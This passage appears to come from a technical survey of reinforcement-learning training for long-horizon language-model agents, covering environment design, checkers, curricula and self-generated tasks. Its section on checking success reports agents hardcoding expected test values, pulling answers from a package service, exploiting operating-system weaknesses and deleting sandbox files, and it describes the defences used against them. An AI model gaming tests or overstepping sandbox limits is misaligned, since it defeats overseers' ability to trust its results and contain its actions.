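Summaries also let a model train on short stretches of work and then run for much longer. In *Reasoning Cache*, the model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of a paragraph or two, discards the reasoning and starts again from the summary. Training rewards each segment based on whether its own answer is correct. Training also reuses stored summaries as starting points, so the model can train on late segments without generating all the earlier ones.

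On a 2025 set of problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, the trained 4-billion-parameter model improved from about 40% with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% with 512,000. With 192,000 tokens it scored 66.3%, while the base model scored 56.7% using the same procedure. Wu, Qu and colleagues then tested both models on problems that the base model had failed in all 256 independent attempts. With 256,000 tokens per attempt, the base model solved 20% of them within 16 attempts, and the trained model solved nearly 35%.

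So a capability boundary depends on the length allowed for each attempt as well as the number of attempts. Sixteen attempts of 256,000 tokens use roughly as much text as 256 attempts of 16,000, so the gain didn't come simply from more computation. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose problems that the first 256 attempts had failed to solve, and another 256 would probably have solved a few.

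Cutting the method's segments to 8,000 tokens made little difference, but at 4,000 nearly half of them ended before reaching an answer, and accuracy fell substantially. Very short summaries also hurt performance. A model that was stronger at reasoning but weaker at following instructions gained less from the method, because it sometimes ignored the summaries or left key details out of them.

The reward is a bigger obstacle for agents. Each segment is rewarded only for its own answer, which discourages a first segment that only explores. A mathematics model can propose an answer after every segment, but in the 50-step repair the tests can't pass until the last segment, so the earlier ones would all score 0. CompactionRL's shared final reward avoids this, but it requires every training rollout to run to the end. Folding is a compromise, since an agent trained with at most 10 branches used an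 average of 32.6 when Sun and colleagues gave it 50 questions at once. However, those questions were independent of one another, unlike the steps of a repair.

### Signs that a limit is too tight

The share of rollouts that hit the limit is the first thing to check. A high share may mean the limit is too low, but it doesn't prove that raising it would help, because failing agents often run long anyway. In *Long-MDR*, incorrect rollouts used more tool calls on average than correct ones at every training step shown.

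The lengths of successful rollouts can help show whether the turn limit is too low. If many successes finish just under the limit, the limit is probably cutting off similar rollouts that would have succeeded. If successes cluster around 20 turns under a limit of 50, raising the limit will do little to help the strategies the agent already uses, although a longer strategy might still exist.

Falling tool use can be good or bad. The 128K model in *LEXIHORIZON* wrote 38% less text per question than its base model and answered more accurately. In the 64K run, tool use fell along with reward and valid answers, which suggests that the context limit was the cause.

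The most direct check is to test the same model with two limits, or to let some of the clipped rollouts continue and count how many succeed. Tai and colleagues report 42.3% on one benchmark with 75 turns and 35.7% with 50, even though the agent averaged about 22 tool calls per rollout late in training. So even when the average is well below the limit, a minority of tasks may need many more turns.

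## Designing the environment

An agent's environment consists of everything it acts on, such as the files, programs or websites behind its tools, and the rules that score the result. The environment's designer chooses which actions the agent can take, what those actions reveal and which outcomes earn reward. The same policy can therefore succeed regularly in one version of a task and never in another.

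### Which actions exist

A language-model agent can affect its environment only through text that the environment accepts as an action. If a strategy needs a tool that doesn't exist, no number of rollouts will make it succeed. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a way to prevent this problem. An agent built practice environments, such as a travel database with tools for looking up hotels, restaurants and transport. For each task, it also had to write one program that solved the task using only those tools and another that checked the answer. If the tools weren't sufficient, the agent added more. Every task could therefore be solved with the available tools, although a policy in training might still never find a solution.

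Some environments make each choice easier by listing the valid actions at every turn. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) does this for simulated household tasks, and the prompt in *TRCA* (2026) requires the model to copy one line of the list word for word. If the list has 20 entries and one is right, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time. Without the list, an agent that writes "wash the cup" may fail only because the environment requires different wording.

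An agent trained with a list of valid actions might come to depend on it. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) compared training in five environments and found especially poor transfer from BabyAI, a set of simple navigation tasks. After training there, one 7-billion-parameter model's success at online shopping fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. The paper suggests that the policy relied on BabyAI's list of valid actions. But an agent trained there without the list can transfer just as badly. BabyAI also rewards going straight to the nearest suitable object, which is poor preparation for tasks with several stages. Testing an agent without the list can show whether it depends on it.

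### What a failed action returns

In one example from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization*, an agent that has to clean a mug gets the reply "Nothing happens." to one of its actions, and then tries going to a sink. An agent can't tell from such a reply whether its action was impossible at that point, named a nonexistent object or was worded wrongly. An error message identifying the problem would let it correct the mistake within the same rollout.

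Clearer error messages can have a large effect on a long task. In the 50-step repair, suppose the agent gets each step right 90% of the time on the first try and can retry a failed step once. If the error message is vague and the retry works half the time, each step succeeds 95% of the time and the whole repair succeeds in 7.7% of rollouts. If a clear message raises the retry's success rate to 90%, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole repair succeeds in 61% of rollouts. This assumes that mistakes are reversible and that the turn limit leaves room for the retries.

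### Saving and restoring the state

Branching a rollout, as described earlier, requires an environment that the system can save partway through and copy. So does restarting training from a point close to success, which a later section covers. Software sandboxes, the isolated computers in which agents run their commands, can now be saved and copied quickly. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model in 51 million small virtual machines, using a system called AgentENV. The magazine Open Source For You reports that AgentENV can save a sandbox's changes in under 100 milliseconds, a negligible delay in a 15-minute rollout, and can copy a running sandbox into as many as 16 others.

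Saved states also protect long rollouts from interruptions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a system that suspends a rollout when its GPUs are needed elsewhere and later resumes it with its full state. Without saved states, interruptions would mostly remove long rollouts. With a 10% chance of interruption each hour, a 15-minute rollout would be lost 2.6% of the time and a four-hour rollout 34% of the time.

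A snapshot covers only what is inside the sandbox. Restoring it can't unsend an email or reverse a purchase on a live website, so environments that allow such actions usually have to replace the outside service with a copy.

### How success is checked

Software environments usually check success with tests. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek accepts an environment only if applying the project developers' own fix makes at least one failing test pass and causes no passing test to fail. This shows that the tests accept a correct fix, but not that they reject incorrect ones.

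A checker that accepts incorrect solutions is especially harmful on hard tasks, because correct solutions are rare. Suppose the agent completes the scheduling repair properly in 0.5% of rollouts, and in another 2% it passes by writing in the exact appointment times that the tests expect. A group of eight rollouts has a 15% chance of containing the shortcut and a 4% chance of containing a real repair. Both get the same reward, so training reinforces the shortcut about four times as often, and the imbalance grows as the shortcut becomes more common. The measured success rate rises as this happens, so a sudden improvement on a task that the base model almost never solved is a good reason to read some of the rollouts.

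DeepSeek's agents often looked for flaws of this kind. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that some extracted answers from a service that supplied software packages, and others exploited recently disclosed weaknesses in the operating system. Agents also deleted files that the sandbox needed to run. DeepSeek restricted each sandbox's permissions and network access, and it counts a rollout as a failure if the agent crashes its environment. (CANOPY, in contrast, discards rollouts when the server is at fault. Discarding crashes that the agent caused would leave it with no reason to avoid them.)

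Preventing leaks is part of building the environment. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 software tasks in more than nine programming languages, with the test files that trigger each bug removed so that the agent can't work backwards from them. Leaks also affect evaluation. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites research showing that a substantial share of reported solutions on SWE-bench came from weak tests or leaked training data.

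Checkers can also be too strict. If the tests require a function name that isn't in the task description, a valid repair with another name scores 0, and training discourages the approach that produced it. DeepSeek uses a separate agent to look for such mismatches between the tests and the description.

### How many environments, and how varied

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, now train on very large collections of environments. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists 85,267 tasks: 50,275 in web search, 24,667 in software repair, 5,908 solved by running code and 4,417 in 1,827 artificial environments for general tool use. MiniMax reported training in hundreds of thousands of real-world environments when it announced its M2.5 model, while its *Forge* reports more than 100,000 environments and agent programs in total. MiniMax's environments included tasks from inside the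 company, according to mlabonne (2026).

Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026) describes environments for software issues, command-line tasks and slide design. For slide design, the environment renders the slides and checks their layout. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a mixture of real and synthetic environments. The published totals aren't comparable, because some reports count tasks, some count environments and some count sandboxes. One environment can use thousands of sandboxes.

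Training in varied environments can help exploration indirectly. A policy that almost never uses a skill successfully in one environment may often succeed with it in another, and training there makes the policy more likely to use the skill everywhere. DeepSeek found evidence for this transfer. Training only on the artificial tool-use tasks substantially improved results on three tool-use benchmarks that had their own tools and environments, while training only on code and search did not.

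Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, attributes gains in other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning to large-scale training on code. However, the training mixture also included terminal work, web development and general tool use, so the contribution of code is hard to isolate. The two developers also started from different models. *Tmax* (2026) offers some support for transfer from a narrower domain. Its 13,565 command-line environments were designed to vary in difficulty and content, and training on them with only a final reward also improved results on SWE-bench Verified and the AIME mathematics problems.

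*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* makes the broadest claim for environments. It used standard training algorithms and attributes essentially all of its post-training gains to the scale, diversity and verifiability of its data and environments. This is a strong argument for investing in environments, but it doesn't separate the three factors, so it doesn't show how much diversity contributed.

### What environments cost to build

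Building environments takes a lot of work, largely because most candidates are unusable. For V3.2, DeepSeek searched millions of reported software issues and their fixes, and less than 5% became working environments, yielding tens of thousands. For V4.1-Flash, one agent checks whether a project can run and designs a task, and another installs the software, writes the tests and removes traces of the solution. Several more agents attempt the task, an inspector reads their attempts, and a repair agent fixes any faults.

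Even finished environments may be faulty. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) put 14,399 Tmax environments through two checks. Language-model judges first removed those with flaws. The second check kept only those that a capable agent could solve within a set budget, which left about 3,500, or 24% of the original pool. This second check may also have removed sound tasks that were hard. DeepSeek's filter for its artificial V3.2 environments has the same weakness, since it kept only tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. A sound task with a success rate of 0.1% would fail that filter about 90% of the time.

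An adjustable environment can be reused for many tasks, which reduces the building work for each one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Trainee to Trainer*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to guide several characters across a grid without collisions. Between training rounds, the model analyzed its failures and changed settings such as the grid size and the number of holes. On tests with three characters, it found valid routes 51.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% after training on a randomly chosen configuration. A random configuration is a weak baseline, and few real environments have a small set of settings that control difficulty so directly. But the approach replaces some of the manual work of reading rollouts and redesigning the environment.

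### A controlled comparison of design choices

Developers usually change many things at once in the work they report. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, varied five factors one at a time: the reward, the model's size, the training questions, the algorithm and the reliability of the tools. Their agents planned trips in TravelPlanner, a benchmark that provides six tools for searching a local database, which includes 3.8 million flight entries. A plan succeeds only if it meets every constraint, including the budget and each hotel's minimum stay.

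The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They first imitated 1,198 successful trajectories from a stronger model, which averaged 9.2 tool calls per trajectory. Reinforcement learning then used 1,000 questions and groups of eight rollouts. The table gives success rates in percent on 1,000 test questions.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
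| Imitation only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| GRPO, pass-or-fail reward | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| GRPO, coarse partial credit | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| GRPO, detailed partial credit | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, detailed credit first, pass-or-fail later | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |
| DAPO | 36.9 | 45.6 | 58.4 |
| ARPO | 37.5 | 47.5 | 58.3 |

DAPO drops groups in which every rollout gets the same reward, and ARPO branches rollouts where the model seems uncertain. Both used coarse credit for the two smaller models and detailed credit for the largest. The GRPO results with the same credit settings are 30.1, 48.2 and 62.8.

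Model size mattered most. Increasing it from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters added 22 to 30 points with GRPO, whereas the choice of reward changed the result by at most 6 points. The imitation stage was probably essential, because the original models almost never produced a successful plan that could be rewarded during reinforcement learning.

The benefit of extra exploration depended on model size. ARPO and DAPO scored about 7 points higher than GRPO with the smallest model but about 4 points lower with the largest, where ARPO also used 49% more GPU time. A larger model succeeds more often without help, so it has less to gain from methods that search for rare successes. Wu and colleagues also conclude that small models benefit from staged rewards and larger ones from detailed credit. The evidence for this is weaker because several of the differences are only 1 to 3 points, which could easily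 be chance on 1,000 questions.

The 3-billion-parameter model's success rate depended heavily on the difficulty of its training questions. It was 25.9% with only hard questions, 45.3% with only easy ones and 49.9% with a mixture. Increasing the number of questions from 100 to 1,000 raised the success rate from 37.5% to 49.9%, but increasing it to 2,000 added less than a percentage point.

Wu and colleagues made tool calls fail at random during training, then tested the 3-billion-parameter model with working tools. Failure rates of up to 5% had little effect, but at 10% learning slowed and the final success rate fell clearly. With about nine calls per rollout, a 10% failure rate means that at least one call fails in roughly 62% of rollouts. The error message may have made this worse because it reported the tool as unavailable, although another call would usually have worked.

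These results come from one benchmark and from models with at most 7 billion parameters. The experiments changed one factor at a time, so they don't show how the factors interact.

### Simulated environments

Attempts take far fewer resources with TravelPlanner's local database than with a live travel service. DeepSeek similarly builds tools that copy the input formats, outputs and rules of real business software. A language model can also act as the environment, writing a plausible response to each action or playing the part of a customer.

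Simulated attempts allow more exploration on the same budget. If a simulated attempt at the 50-step repair uses a tenth of the resources of a real one, the budget for 8 real rollouts covers 80 simulated ones, and signal coverage rises from 4% to 34%. But the agent can discover only what the simulator represents. A language model simulating a scheduling program it has never seen could generate a convincing time function without the bug that the agent needs to find. It could also accept a repair that would fail in the real program, or lose an earlier edit.

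Simulated users are another source of error. In *AutoForge*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2025) identify unstable simulated users as an obstacle to training, because an agent's reward can depend on the user's mistake. They adjust the training algorithm to reduce this effect, and report better results on three agent benchmarks and gains outside the training domain. Testing some of the successful strategies in the real system is still the surest way to find out whether the simulator rewarded any that don't work.

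### Facts the base model does not have

Interaction might seem to free an agent from the limits of its base model, since tools can return facts that were never in the pretraining data. In the notation from the first section, the probability of a rollout is

P(rollout) = ∏ π(a_t | h_t) × P(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t)

where the product runs over the turns. The second factor belongs to the environment, so an observation can contain something that the model would never have written, such as the contents of a private file. The first factor still belongs to the policy. If the policy almost never takes the action that opens the file, the file's contents almost never reach it.

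Suppose a log entry reveals the cause of the scheduling bug. An agent that reads it completes the repair 60% of the time, and one that doesn't read it always fails. If the agent opens the log in one rollout in five, it succeeds 12% of the time, and training has plenty of successes to reinforce. If it opens the log in one rollout in a thousand, it succeeds 0.06% of the time, and the entry does little to help exploration even though it was available in every rollout.

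GRPO also adjusts only the probabilities of tokens that the model wrote, so the text returned by tools isn't a training target. Training mainly strengthens the habit of looking for information and using it. Wu and colleagues tested their travel agents on general-knowledge questions with a Wikipedia search tool. The smallest model's average score rose from 11.5% after imitation to 25.6% after GRPO with coarse credit, although travel planning had taught it few of the answers. The largest model's score rose only from 41.9% to 42.9% with coarse credit and fell to 36.7% with detailed credit, so this habit doesn't always transfer.

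The designer can make the revealing action more likely without changing the policy. If the failing test in the scheduling program prints the location of the log, a model that already follows up on error messages is more likely to open the log.

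## Choosing and ordering the training tasks

Building a good environment doesn't settle which tasks the policy should practice on, or when. A curriculum is a rule that decides this. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) treats curricula as an indirect form of exploration, in which the policy samples as before but on tasks where it has a reasonable chance of success.

### Why tasks of middling difficulty teach most

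Signal coverage peaks at a success rate of 50%, as shown earlier, and so does the size of the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* calculates that, with large groups, a task with success rate p contributes a gradient proportional to √(p(1 − p)) under GRPO, and to p(1 − p) without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The table gives each as a share of its maximum.

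| Success rate | Without the division | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 64% | 80% |
| 5% | 19% | 44% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 14% |

The extra weight that the division gives to hard tasks therefore doesn't move the peak.

In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) give another argument for training on tasks of middling difficulty. They compare the starting policy with the best policy available under a penalty of strength β for drifting from it. They state that, for a task with success rate p, the distance between the two policies is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which also peaks at 50%. However, this formula is an approximation for strong penalties rather than a true lower bound. At p = 0.5 and β = 1, the distance is 0.120, slightly below the stated minimum of 0.125. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the distance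 is 6.5 at a 5% success rate and 4.3 at 50%. So the policy may have more to learn from hard tasks overall, even though it learns less from each rollout.

Experiments on short problems support choosing tasks of middling difficulty. Bae and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on only the mathematics problems in that range, and report average gains of 4.2 and 4.5 points across five benchmarks. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) tested three target success rates on Countdown, a puzzle where the model must reach a given number using simple arithmetic. A target of 50% worked better than 30%, which filled batches with problems the model never solved, or 70%, which filled them with problems it always solved.

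### Selecting a band and moving it

A difficulty band is a range of success rates, such as 25% to 50%. Training with a moving band repeats four steps:

1. Sample several rollouts of each candidate task from the current policy.
2. Estimate the task's success rate as the share of rollouts that succeed.
3. Train on the tasks whose estimates fall inside the band, and draw more candidates until the batch is full.
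4. When performance on a separate set of tasks from the band stops improving, move the band toward lower success rates.

The estimates are rough. If the band accepts tasks with 3 to 5 successes in 8 rollouts, a task with a true success rate of 50% gets in 71% of the time, and one with a true rate of 20% gets in 20% of the time. *SPEED-RL* (2025) saves rollouts by screening each problem with 4 to 8 attempts and generating the rest of the group only for problems that pass. This is risky for very hard tasks. An agent with 90% success per step on the 50-step repair would fail all eight screening attempts 96% of the time, so trainers who screen this way should test rejected tasks again later.

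Success rates also change as the policy learns. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) followed 1,495 grade-school problems from the GSM8K set through a GRPO run. Of the 270 problems that started in the medium band (success rates of 37.5% to 62.5%), 41% had left after 100 training steps, and only 56 problems were in the band at the end. Another 104 problems had entered it by then, for a total of 160. Part of this turnover is noise, because 32 attempts per problem leave a standard error of about 9 points near the middle of the band. The ranking of the problems was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between start and finish. A trainer can therefore rank tasks once, but has to keep re-estimating which ones lie in the band.

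Re-estimating success rates takes a lot of environment time for agents. At the *LEGO-RL* average of 15.3 minutes per rollout, eight rollouts on each of 1,000 software tasks would take about 2,040 environment-hours, about as much as 16 training updates in that setup. Counting successes in the training rollouts requires no extra rollouts, but it gives no new information about tasks left out of the batch.

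### Building long problems from short ones

A difficulty band is useful only if some tasks fall inside it. If the available problems are all too easy, a trainer can combine them into harder ones. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues chained GSM8K problems so that each answer supplied a number for the next problem. For example, the answer to one problem might be a babysitter's earnings, and the next problem might involve a wallet that costs ten times that amount. The model saw the whole chain at once and earned a reward only for the final answer.

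A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained for 200 steps on single problems, then for 200 steps on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. Three comparison runs used the same compute without this ordering. The table gives accuracy in percent by the length of the test chain.

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
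| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| All five lengths in random order | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lengths in rising order | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 2.2 |

The untrained model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 69% of chains of two, but it solved only 35.1%. The researchers attribute the gap to skills that single problems don't exercise, such as keeping track of earlier results. Each stage of training also prepared the model for the next one. Training on chains of up to three raised its accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6% before it had trained on any chains of that length.

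On chains of six, seven and eight problems, all longer than those in training, the ordered model still outperformed the untrained one at pass@128, so its capability boundary had expanded by that measure. A model trained only on single problems did not outperform the untrained one. The ordered model also did better on unrelated tests, including AIME 2024, where its accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%.

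The random-order run used the same chains and compute, yet it ended 22 points below the untrained model on chains of two. A lack of reward can't explain that loss, so the run may have become unstable for some other reason. The benefit of ordering over mixing is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table.

### How ordering can reduce the cost

*h1* also sketches a proof of why direct training on long chains fails. The gradient's signal-to-noise ratio grows in proportion to N × s, where N is the number of rollouts and s is the success rate. A chain of H steps that each succeed with probability q has a success rate of q^H, so a useful update needs on the order of 1/q^H rollouts, which grows exponentially with H.

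With a curriculum, the policy starts on step k only after it has mastered the earlier steps, so its success rate depends mostly on the new step. For a chain of H steps to work, each step's failure rate has to fall to roughly 1/H. Near that rate, failures are rare and the training signal weakens, so each update needs a number of rollouts proportional to H. Perfect rewards for every step would give the same scaling.

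In the earlier example of 20 steps that each succeed half the time, an agent trained directly on the full task succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training adds one step at a time and raises each step's success rate to 99% before adding the next, every stage starts with an overall success rate between 41% and 50%.

The proof assumes that every new step has a reasonable chance of success from the start, that each depth has its own parameters, and that the policy doesn't forget earlier steps. The first assumption is the most likely to fail. In the version of the 50-step repair where one step needs an idea that the model has once in a thousand rollouts, the stage that adds this step succeeds at most once in a thousand. The full task succeeds once in 1,600, so the curriculum saves very little.

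Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026) state the condition more generally in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*. A curriculum saves samples exactly when its stages together need fewer samples than learning the final task directly. If the final task would take 100,000 samples and five stages take 10 each, the curriculum needs 50. Bu and colleagues prove that a curriculum saves samples this way in a simplified transformer, both when the reasoning gets longer in stages and when hints gradually disappear (the subject of a later section). Their base model spreads its probability evenly over the valid next steps, so the proof again doesn't cover a valid step that the model almost never takes.

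### Mixtures that order themselves

A trainer may not need to impose an order on the tasks. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyze a small transformer that already knows each basic operation and has to learn to apply L of them in sequence. With only a final reward, it can learn short problems, but beyond a critical length the gradient is exponentially small. When training mixes problems of different lengths, the short ones dominate the updates at first. As the model masters them, it starts to solve slightly longer ones, which then dominate the updates.

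This relay depends on the ratio between neighboring task lengths. If a policy solves tasks of some length 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it solves tasks twice as long 81% of the time, tasks ten times as long 35% of the time, and tasks 50 times as long 0.5% of the time. In the analysis, small ratios give steady progress, and large ones give long plateaus followed by sudden jumps. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. The models progressed smoothly from easy to hard problems when the lengths were closely spaced, but with wide gaps they made no progress on the longer multiplications for a long time, and on some they never improved.

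Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested mixtures on a task that the base model could not solve. The model had to find the path from the center of a star-shaped graph to the end of one branch. The hard graphs had ten branches of ten nodes each, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model never solved one when trained on these alone. Ordinary GRPO without the division failed, as did three methods designed to give credit for individual steps or to encourage varied attempts. When half of the training examples were graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve about 85% of the hard graphs with no change to the algorithm.

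Two other kinds of easy graph didn't help. With two long branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. With five branches of two nodes each, it learned to look up the answer directly and never had to back out of a wrong branch. In both cases the average training reward rose to about 0.5 and stopped there because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. Tracking success separately for each difficulty level would reveal this. When Prakash and Buvanesh combined all four kinds of graph in equal shares, the model learned the hard ones, so a trainer who can't tell which easier tasks are useful can include them all.

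### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for curricula in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which is that curricula extend what the base model can solve. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics in three rounds. In each round, they had the model attempt every training problem up to 256 times with each of three random seeds, and sorted the problems into five groups by how many attempts the first success took. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the edge of its ability, and ran GRPO on a range of groups that included both hard problems and ones that would produce some reward.

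Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had failed in all 256 attempts. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350 because the trained models also failed 38 problems that the base models had solved.

These results don't show that ordering extends the boundary. The teacher's solutions introduced behavior that the model's own sampling didn't supply, and the comparison with ordinary GRPO changes both the teaching and the ordering. Some starting scores are also oddly low. One of the five models, a version of Qwen3 distilled from DeepSeek-R1, solved only 15.2% of a standard set of competition problems with one attempt at each. A tight output limit or a formatting problem could have caused that, in which case part of the improvement came from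 learning to finish an answer.

### Two results against simple ordering

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found no consistent benefit from ordering training problems by difficulty. They trained six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on synthetic deduction problems: two kinds of arithmetic word problem, and puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. They tested the models on harder problems than any in training. They compared five strategies with the same number of updates. One sampled all difficulties at random, two moved from easy to hard, and two moved from hard to easy.

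GRPO helped a great deal, but the order of the problems barely mattered. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, solved 4% of the hardest training problems of one arithmetic type before training and 94% afterwards with either random or easy-to-hard order. On much harder problems of the same type, it went from almost none to 53% with random order and 52% with easy-to-hard order. Mordig and colleagues caution that they tested only fixed schedules and compared final accuracy, so a curriculum might still speed up learning or work better if it adapted to the model.

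Li and colleagues tested an adaptive curriculum on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaging the results over three runs. The curriculum moved through five overlapping bands of success rates, from 62.5–87.5% down to 12.5–37.5%.

| Training | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Plain GRPO | 64.4% |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | 65.2% |
| Medium band throughout (37.5–62.5%) | 64.5% |
| Moving band, up to 25–50% | 65.9% |
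| Moving band, continued to 12.5–37.5% | 64.1% |

Staying in the medium band, where each rollout should be most informative, was no better than no selection. Moving to the next harder band helped in all three runs, but continuing to the hardest band cancelled the gain in all three. The differences are small, as 1.4 points is about 19 test problems. The scoring favored the other methods, which got credit for their best test score at any point in training, while Li and colleagues chose the moving band's checkpoint without looking at the test set. The moving band also had slightly fewer problems to train on.

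Difficulty may not be the only cause of the drop in the hardest band. In two of the three runs, the model's accuracy on a separate set of problems had already fallen sharply when training continued in the previous band. Li and colleagues returned to the best checkpoint before moving to the hardest band, but they didn't test how another 100 updates of a different kind would have affected that checkpoint.

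### When order matters

The studies tested different things. In some, the comparison run had no easy tasks, and in others, it had the same tasks in a different order.

| Study | Hardest training tasks at the start | Compared with | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *h1* | 3.6% solved | Same lengths in random order, or one length only | Equal compute |
| Prakash and Buvanesh | None solved | Hard tasks only | Same limit on steps or hours for most runs |
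| Cai and colleagues | Some unsolved in 256 attempts | Plain GRPO | Extra measurement and teaching |
| Mordig and colleagues | At least 4% solved on the arithmetic tasks | Same tasks in random order | Equal updates |
| Li and colleagues | 12.5–37.5% solved, by selection | Medium band or all tasks | Unequal |

Ordering the tasks helps little when the hard ones already produce some successes. Even a 4% success rate gives 28% signal coverage with groups of eight, so Mordig and colleagues' models could learn from their hardest training problems immediately. Their random order also included easy problems built from the same inference steps, and with such a mixture, training should progress from easy to hard without an imposed order. Prakash and Buvanesh's hard graphs gave no reward until training included easier graphs that required the same search. Both results fit the view that the range of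 tasks matters more than their sequence.

The order of tasks can still matter when problems require looking very many steps ahead. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, trained models on correct answers to logic problems, so exploration played no part. At equal compute, on problems that required looking up to 128 steps ahead, a curriculum only sped up learning, by a factor of 1.25 to 2.27. With up to 256 steps, the model reached 98% accuracy with the curriculum and 45% without it. Training stalled at 128 steps when the difficulty rose 64 steps at a time, but reached 256 when it rose 8 at a time.

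The results so far in this section all come from models that write a single answer. Evidence from agents is thinner and doesn't isolate the order of tasks. In *GRADUS*, Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) extracted the rules of tool environments, such as an airline's booking system, and combined them into increasingly demanding tasks. Training on these tasks raised a 30-billion-parameter model's success on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, from 59% to 89% when a strong model wrote the tasks and to 76% when a weaker one did. These gains combine the effects of the new tasks and their order. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes agent training with separate curricula for time limits, environments and tasks, but does not systematically measure whether shorter early rollouts made training more efficient. *KLong* (2026) also raises time limits in stages, much like the turn schedules described earlier.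 *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) starts agents near the goal and moves the starting point backward.

The most direct evidence on task choice for agents is the TravelPlanner comparison in the previous section, where a mixture of difficulties worked better than easy questions alone and far better than hard ones alone. This agrees with the single-answer results on mixtures, but it does not show whether ordering the tasks helps.

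For the scheduling program, a sensible set of tasks would include bugs that take 5, 10, 20 and 50 steps to fix. At 90% success per step, the policy starts with success rates of 59%, 35%, 12% and 0.5%. If training raises the rate on 10-step repairs to 90% and the skill carries over to longer ones, the 50-step repair should succeed 59% of the time. If a step needs a rare idea, the policy needs a different kind of easy task, a bug with a short fix that depends on the same idea but makes the idea easier to find. Collections of real bugs may contain no such task, in which case someone has to write one or a model has to invent one during training.

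## Letting the model generate its own tasks

Human-written tasks run out quickly in agent training. AppWorld supplies only 90, and once a policy has mastered most of them, few groups still contain both successes and failures. A fixed list also can't adjust as the policy improves, so tasks that suit it now may be too easy after a few hundred updates. Some environments have no training tasks at all. *CuES* (Mai, Zhai et al., 2025) describes agents that have working tools but no goals to practice on. One response is to have a model write the tasks, often the same model that then trains on them.

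### The proposer-solver loop

The full method repeats five steps:

1. A model in the role of proposer (some papers call it the challenger) explores the environment, for example by calling its tools.
2. The proposer writes a task and a checker, usually a short program that tests the result.
3. A filter removes tasks that are broken, trivial or too similar to others.
4. A solver attempts the remaining tasks and trains on its scores.
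5. The solver's results steer the next proposals, either through a reward for the proposer or through information in its prompt.

The task proposer and the solver can be separate copies of one base model or a single model with two prompts. Some systems generate only one batch of tasks, so the tasks don't adapt to the solver's progress.

In self-play on software bugs, the proposer breaks a working program and the solver repairs it. For example, the proposer could remove the correction for clock changes from the scheduling program's shared time function. A repair is known to exist because the original code worked, and the tests that passed before the change and fail after it serve as the checker. Breaking the function takes one edit, but tracing the fault may take dozens of steps, so the proposer can create bugs that are much harder to fix than to introduce.

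### Tasks that come with tests

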